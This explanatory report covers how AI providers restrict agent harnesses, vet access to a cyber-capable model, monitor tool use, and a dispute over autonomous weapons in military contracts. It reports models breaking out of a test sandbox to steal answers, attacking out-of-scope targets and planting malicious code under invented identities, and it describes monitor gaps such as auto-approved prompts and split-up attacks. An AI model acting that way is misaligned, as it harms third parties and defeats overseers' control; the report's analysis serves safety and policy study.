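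Even software makers that lost direct access could often continue this way. In June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all of its direct capacity for Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. According to VentureBeat, Windsurf then asked users to supply their own API keys. Anthropic has been stricter with competitors. In the same week as the January block, employees of rival developer xAI lost access to Claude in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using the service to build competing products. That ban depended on who was using Claude, and other customers could still use Cursor.

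Allowing outside software to call an unmodified program leaves another gap in restrictions on tools. For example, OpenClaw could have Claude Code write a command, then run that command in its own shell. The model's output would reach a tool that Anthropic didn't supply, even though Anthropic's program is intact and the login never leaves it. Google's terms allow a similar arrangement. Both companies can protect the login without knowing what the outside agent does with the output.

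### If the purpose were safety

If Anthropic considered a new model too dangerous to use with an unsupervised shell, it might release the model only in Claude Code, with an approval step that nobody could remove. It could reuse its login checks, but it would first have to close the API to outside harnesses or inspect each customer's software before granting access. Closing the API to outside harnesses would take the model away from companies that build their own products on Claude. Inspecting each customer's software would resemble OpenAI's old review of GPT-3 applications, but the applications would be far more complicated.

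Anthropic would also have to change Claude Code's default of letting a classifier approve commands. Controlling the harness would let the company release a version with a stricter approval step and refuse connections from older versions, so the change would reach all honest users within days. It would have to restrict `claude -p` as well, or another agent could collect the model's commands and run them elsewhere.

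A safety limit would need much stronger checks against software that imitates the official harness. When a few hundred programmers evade a rule about cost, the provider loses some money and may detect them by their heavy usage. But a single skilled attacker may be enough to defeat the purpose of a rule about dangerous tools, and one who sends few requests is harder to notice. Attestation could make imitation harder, but attackers can use the official harness too. The spies whom Anthropic detected in September 2025 had built their system around Claude Code.

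Stricter checks would probably catch more innocent users. Both companies banned users they later reinstated, and neither had to weigh those errors against a serious danger. A provider enforcing a safety limit might reasonably suspend access before investigating. It would then need enough staff to answer appeals quickly, and a penalty that applies only to the one service, which Google has now promised.

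Competition would be a harder problem than any of this. OpenCode accepted ChatGPT subscriptions within about a day of losing its connection to Claude, and in June Anthropic abandoned a billing change while OpenAI was courting its customers. Losing unsupervised shell access would disrupt programmers' work more than a billing change, so many would leave for a provider that still allowed it, unless Anthropic's model were far ahead or its main rivals had the same limit.

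## Vetted access to models rated highest for cyber risk

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Customers may connect it to a shell and let it run unsupervised, but OpenAI limits what it will do there and relaxes the limits for people it has vetted. These conditions are meant for safety, unlike the bans on outside agent software.

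### What the Critical rating means

Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, a level no earlier model had reached. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working exploits (methods of attack) without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI adds that Astra can do such work "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes a model in a harness.

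One of the tests behind the rating, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%. In case Astra had already seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

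In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. For the benchmarks, Astra had the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, so those results don't show what general users can get from the model.

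### What general users of Astra do not get

OpenAI at first reserved Astra's advanced security work for a small group of testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI withholds some uses from unvetted users, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale with agents and developing exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse disallowed requests and added classifiers that monitor the conversation. If the classifiers flag a message, a second model checks it against OpenAI's list of threats and can block the answer.

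OpenAI measured how the safeguards affected tasks that defenders need. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With the looser safeguards for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a customer's own defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The safeguards made about as much difference as removing every tool did in the Lean experiments.

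Attackers will try harder than the users in that test. OpenAI also collected prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them before any classifier intervened, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies looked for tricks that would work across many requests and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated search found some that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

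The limits also vary by account. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can make the model refuse more, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. A business that serves many people through the API can label each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. This is more precise than the account bans providers used in earlier cases.

### Why a flagged task stops through the API

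A separate monitor looks for harm the user did not ask for, such as an agent deleting data or sending it somewhere without permission. OpenAI applies this monitor to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can interrupt the work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the flagged action and decide whether to continue. Through the API, the task stops and the customer cannot resume it.

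OpenAI's only stated reason for the difference is that its ability to intervene depends on the product. The difference probably exists because OpenAI wrote the harness in ChatGPT and Codex, so it can show the user a question and wait for an answer. An API customer's harness may be running overnight with nobody watching, and one line of code could answer "yes" to every question OpenAI sent. OpenAI can stop the task without relying on software it cannot inspect.

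When API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, OpenAI can alert the customer but cannot link the requests into one session or pause it automatically. OpenAI does not use the monitor in the Chat Completions interface, because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. That explanation may not account for harnesses like mini-SWE-agent, which never declare a tool, though the checks for deliberate misuse would still apply to them.

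The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent can do damage before the monitor reacts. The sample clause would hold every command until a person approved it, which is stricter in theory, but people approve almost everything. OpenAI also has a narrower approval rule, which instructs Astra to ask the user before certain consequential steps, such as making a purchase. In simulated office work, this instruction reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Requiring approval may therefore add little when a model already rarely causes harm.

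### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August:

- Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards, for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins.
- Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, including building exploits and testing whether they work.

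OpenAI created the Red tier because its general models still refuse the most advanced requests when the outer safeguards are off. In a test of such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access completed 95.0%. Astra, also with Blue access, later completed 3.5%.

Applicants must pass identity checks and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI then decides whether to approve them based on the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI allows them to work only on systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* directs most companies to Blue and requires separate approval for Red.

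GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, followed on 5 November and is also rated Critical. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that only a select group of Red customers could use it at first, through Codex or the API. By default, OpenAI accepts their API requests only from approved networks, so a stolen API key should be useless elsewhere. But this rule doesn't restrict where the agent's commands go, so an agent on an approved office network could still attack any machine that the network can reach.

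OpenAI's advice on harnesses is closer to the sample clause. The company recommends running security agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. It also "strongly" encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review in Codex, in which a second model checks any command that would run outside the isolated area and can block it. Both measures are optional, so a vetted customer can give OpenAI's strongest security model unrestricted shell access without supervision.

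### The honeypot test

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In July, models had gone outside the scope of an OpenAI test on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent attacks a practice target and must retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity and limited the agents' network access to installing software packages through an internal proxy. According to OpenAI's later account, the models got past this restriction on their tools by combining flaws in its research environment and in the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and took the answers from Hugging Face's database.

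The honeypot test recreates that temptation. OpenAI takes the hardest ExploitGym exercises and hides a second flag in a supporting service that the agent has no permission to attack. One such service is a Python package registry with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking into the registry takes about as much effort as one of the easier exercises. The test counts any attack on the supporting service as a violation, even if the agent has failed at its real task many times.

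Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without safety instructions. That is a large improvement on this test over GPT-5.6-Cyber, which did so in 5.51%. When OpenAI added the instructions it uses in deployment, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. This further fall is harder to interpret, because zero violations in *n* runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.07% would take more than 4,000 runs without a violation.

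A good result here does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. Astra also made no attacks on the honeypots in September, and OpenAI warned then that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. In its written reasoning, Astra often considered whether an exercise was deliberately impossible, but a real customer's task seldom would be.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran another test before Astra's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes exercises in which another model simulated the whole environment and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In some runs it invented identities and contributed useful work to an open-source project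 so that the project would later accept malicious code. Yet on the honeypot test, Sol had attacked in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and Astra in none. The two tests rank the same models in opposite orders, so neither reliably measures whether a model respects boundaries in general.

The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra went out of bounds in AISI's simulations. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. This suggests that Daybreak customers should state the limits in full. But Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much that affected its behaviour.

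Asking permission was also an unreliable safeguard. Astra often asked the simulated user before acting, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, in some cases after recognising that they were automated. A harness with an approval step would need to block the command until a person answered.

The honeypot test also doesn't cover dishonest customers. If a customer falsely tells the model that a hospital has agreed to a security test, a model that stays perfectly within its instructions will attack the hospital. The checks on applicants and OpenAI's misuse monitoring are meant to catch such lies.

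### Anthropic and Google take a similar approach

At the end of September, Google offered its new model Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that these defenders can use it without cyber guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program. This arrangement is closer to Daybreak Blue, which also gives defenders a general model with fewer restrictions, than to Daybreak Red, which offers specially trained models.

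A week later, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, compared with OpenAI's two. The programme absorbed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. All three companies restrict who may use a capability rather than which tools anyone may connect.

These similar policies reduce the competitive pressure a company would face if it alone limited access for safety. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away would now also face vetting for this work at the other two leading developers.

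Competition could still weaken the vetting. Shao describes security as an important way for OpenAI to sell to businesses, and cites a forecast that companies worldwide will spend $51.3 billion on AI security this year, nearly double last year's figure. A provider that approves more applicants and refuses fewer requests will sell more, so none of the three has an obvious commercial reason to be the strictest.

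### What the conditions restrict

OpenAI's conditions fall into five groups, and only some of them limit what an agent can do once it is running.

| What is restricted | Main conditions | Compulsory? | Effect on a connected shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Application, identity check, hardware key | Yes, for individuals in Daybreak | None, once the person is approved |
| The network | API requests from approved networks | By default, for GPT-6 Cyber | None on where commands go |
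| The target | Only systems the user may test | Yes | Forbids some uses of the shell |
| The harness | Isolation, auto-review | No, only recommended | Blocks some commands before they run |
| The model's behaviour | Refusals, classifiers, training to respect scope | Yes, but looser for vetted users | Stops the model from writing some commands |

Limits on the model's behaviour are the main substitute for a tool restriction. They apply in any harness, because the model has to write a command before software can run it. They also solve two of the problems that the sample clause could not, because OpenAI does not have to define a shell and enforces the limits on its own servers without relying on the customer to obey.

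The rule about targets only partly replaces a tool restriction. It allows the shell but forbids using it against other people's machines, which addresses the danger more directly than banning shells would. OpenAI can often see an address in the traffic, but it cannot always tell who owns the machine or whether the owner agreed to a test.

The behavioural limits are narrower than the sample clause in one respect. They block help with cyberattacks but allow ordinary commands that a careless agent could use to wipe its owner's disk. OpenAI relies on the model's training and the misalignment monitor to prevent that. An attacker can also divide an operation into steps that look harmless separately, as the spies using Claude Code did. OpenAI plans for this threat, including cases where the steps are spread over several accounts and products.

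### Defenders who lose useful work

Safeguards that stop attackers also stop people trying to fix software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

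Every month that a capable defender waits for approval leaves some serious software flaws unfixed, and the loss could be substantial. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has released fixes for many of them. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. Each Linux exploit could give an attacker with an ordinary account full control of a machine, which shows why OpenAI is cautious.

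Tiers reduce the disadvantage to defenders but do not remove it. Since November, OpenAI has been extending early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. Defenders who never apply may still benefit, because OpenAI lets approved partners build its security models into their products and services. But the criteria may favour established companies. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software has less to show in an application, although the software may matter just as much. OpenAI could give such maintainers a simpler route to Blue access.

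### Stolen and resold access

Someone other than the vetted customer can end up using the account. OpenAI's threat planning for Astra includes compromised accounts of trusted users and work outside an approved scope. The thieves who abused Azure OpenAI needed only API keys that its customers had left on public websites. A hardware key makes it much harder to take over an individual's login, and the approved-network rule should make a copied API key useless outside those networks.

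An intruder in a customer's network or a dishonest employee could still send requests from an approved address. Access through partners adds another risk, because a partner's customers may reach the model through the partner's product without applying to OpenAI. OpenAI would then depend on the partner to know who they are.

These weaknesses are a reason to keep monitoring vetted users, as OpenAI does, and to require isolation, which it now only recommends. If the customer enforced isolation on the machines where the agent runs, it would limit the damage from a stolen account, because a thief with only the login could not switch it off. It would give less protection against a thief who ran the agent in their own harness.

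### Open-weight models follow within months

Vetting works only while the dangerous capability stays on a provider's servers. In October the research group Epoch AI published its estimate of the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap holds, somebody will release a downloadable model with roughly Astra's skills in March or April 2027. Its users will not have to apply for access, and no known method of building limits into weights would reliably restrict what they do with it.

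The date is only a rough guide, because matching a leading model on a benchmark does not guarantee the same success against a whole company network, and the gap may widen or narrow. It still implies that OpenAI's restrictions will lose much of their value within a year, since refusing help to unvetted defenders would protect few people once attackers can download an equally capable model.

The months before then are useful if defenders spend them finding and fixing flaws and the owners of the affected machines install the fixes. That is the best argument for giving vetted defenders access early and quickly. It also suggests that OpenAI should review each restriction on Astra as open-weight models catch up, and keep the strictest conditions for whichever newer model is still ahead.

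## The dispute over autonomous weapons in US military contracts

A provider risks far more by refusing the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, than by turning away a subscriber or a security researcher. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits from its military terms, one of them on autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar the company from all federal work. On the same day, OpenAI signed a contract that it says protects similar limits by technical means.

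### What Anthropic's terms excluded

Much of what is known comes from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

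Anthropic tailors its usage policy for some government customers. The department's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Anthropic publicly calls fully autonomous weapons.

The court described these bans as a "purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company therefore had little more control than the developer of an open-weight model, although it knew who its user was.

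### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

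At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through suppliers. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

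The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

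### Who should decide

The department holds that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how the country fights, within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential military software creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

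As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Even that role would worry a military planner, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military operations.

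According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes. If so, it mainly objected to a company having a say, not to losing a planned use. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that private companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are ultimately the duty of states.

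Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on weapons by telling the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the department's military expertise. He also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

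The argument about reliability will weaken as models improve. The department already tests each new Claude model before using it, so the two sides could have agreed on tests that a model must pass before it directs a weapon, though they would also have needed to agree on who judged the results. The department's argument is a good reason to choose a supplier that accepts its terms. The courts were left to consider whether it also justified punishing the supplier that didn't.

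### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

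On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By August it had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

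The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

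At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used much the same point to argue for keeping Claude away from autonomous weapons, but such a warning from a supplier may also give a customer a reason to drop the product.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

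The department has found other suppliers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026). Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the limit on weapons. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a company that insists on such a limit, not whether the company could enforce it.

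### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it quotes is weaker on weapons. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

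This sentence adds little to existing rules. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, the department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the department approved such a weapon under that policy, the sentence would probably not stop it from using OpenAI's model to direct the weapon. The Intercept likewise concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

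OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting them. The published extract gives a date for the directive but not for "law, regulation, or Department policy". The full contract, which is not public, might settle the question.

Other parts of the deal are also hard to check. The Intercept obtained a contract document describing models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed it was the final version but later said it was not. The government blacked out the corresponding section of the February contract for classified networks.

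OpenAI relies more on three practical measures: it runs the model only in the cloud, it operates its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and its security-cleared staff work with the department. OpenAI argues that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy alone. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not see whether the department was obeying its policy. In an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival just after losing the department's business.

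### What cloud-only deployment would prevent

OpenAI says the department could not power fully autonomous weapons with its model because this "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model runs on or near the weapon. Some weapons do require this. A drone that must keep attacking after an enemy jams its radio cannot depend on a distant server, and a gun that shoots down missiles may not have time to wait for one to respond. But many other weapons could still use a model running on a distant server.

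| Connection | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs aboard a drone or missile | Yes | The weights stay in the cloud |
| The model guides a weapon while its radio is jammed | Yes | The weapon cannot reach the model |
| The model sends instructions to an armed drone over a working link | No | The drone only has to receive them |
| The model chooses a target and software loads it into a missile before launch | No | The missile no longer needs the model |
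| The model writes the code that a weapon uses to find targets | No | The code runs without the model |

The third connection is practical, since the motorised gun that OpenAI cut off in January 2025 used a hosted model. That gun was not fully autonomous because a person gave it orders, but a program could have sent the model descriptions of camera images instead. A drone circling slowly over an area could wait a few seconds for each reply.

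In the fourth case, the model might pick a building from satellite images and pass its coordinates to a missile. If nobody checks the choice, no human has decided on the target. Keeping a model in the cloud therefore doesn't ensure that a person approves what is done with its answers.

OpenAI's safety software would have to catch these cases. A classifier could probably recognise a request to rank targets, but the request may look the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will fire on the targets. Blocking every such request would also stop supervised work that the contract allows. Any provider has the same difficulty checking an approval step on the customer's side.

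The cleared staff may be the most useful of the three measures, because they could ask how a unit has connected the model and learn things that never pass through the API. But OpenAI has not said how many there are, or whether they may inspect weapons systems. They would also have a lot to watch, since GenAI.mil, just one of the department's systems, had 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

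If these measures work as described, they also give OpenAI more power over military operations than Anthropic had. Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no ability to do so. OpenAI says it keeps "full control" of its safety software and can update its classifiers. If it blocked an operation that the department considered lawful, it would be using the kind of veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". OpenAI may have more freedom than Google, but there is no public evidence that it has used that freedom against the department's wishes.

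### "Fully autonomous" under the five tests

The first difficulty is defining which weapons the ban covers. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Adding "fully" could narrow this to weapons that involve no person at all. The ban would then not cover a system if an officer approved its list of 200 targets with one click, just as a single click separates a level 4 agent from a level 5 agent. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model that only ranks targets for other software to attack, or a defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles.

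A clearer term would require a person to examine and approve each target before an attack, with enough time and information to refuse. It would also have to specify whether approval expires, since people can move into a building after an officer approves a strike on it. Even then, officers might approve targets as automatically as programmers approve commands.

The term had some binding force. The companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the department had agreed to Anthropic's policy. The department knew about the limits but accepted them only until it wanted a broader contract.

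Detecting violations was much harder, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and even asking questions was risky. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He gave this as one reason for calling the company a risk, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. A contractual right to request information does little to help a developer detect violations if the customer treats questions as disloyalty.

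Anthropic also had no way to stop the military from using a model it had already delivered in breach of its terms. It could withhold later models or go to court. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract, which might be more effective because OpenAI controls the servers. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere in April, which suggests that either company would find it hard to get a court order during a war.

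One company's refusal to allow its model in autonomous weapons probably has little effect on what the military can do if the department can use another company's model, since the leading models are similar enough for many tasks. The limit would matter more if every leading developer insisted on it. But the eight agreements announced in May all allow lawful use, so the department has little reason to accept a stricter term from anyone else.

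### When the customer is stronger than the supplier

Most customers who dislike a provider's terms can only switch providers, but the government could also pressure other customers to leave. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. Other suppliers will have noticed, whatever the courts finally decide. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands.

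Anthropic's strongest power was to refuse a new contract. Its refusal kept Claude out of an agreement that allowed every lawful use, but did not limit the models that replaced Claude. A company that stays, as OpenAI did, may be able to influence how the military uses its model, though it also has more to lose if it objects later.

Publicity can give a supplier some leverage before or soon after it signs a contract. On 2 March, days after announcing its deal, OpenAI said the department had agreed to an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI announced no similar change to the wording on weapons.

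Publicising a breach of contract is much harder once a model is running on a classified network. An engineer who discovered one could report it to colleagues with the right clearance, but would risk prosecution by giving classified details to a journalist. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained in July that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Without it, neither the public nor most rival suppliers can compare the guardrails each company has obtained.

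Congress could pass a law requiring a person to approve each target. Because the new contracts allow only lawful uses, this requirement would apply under all of them, regardless of a supplier's bargaining power. Congress could also give inspectors with security clearances the right to examine how the department connects models to weapons, a right that no supplier is publicly known to have obtained.
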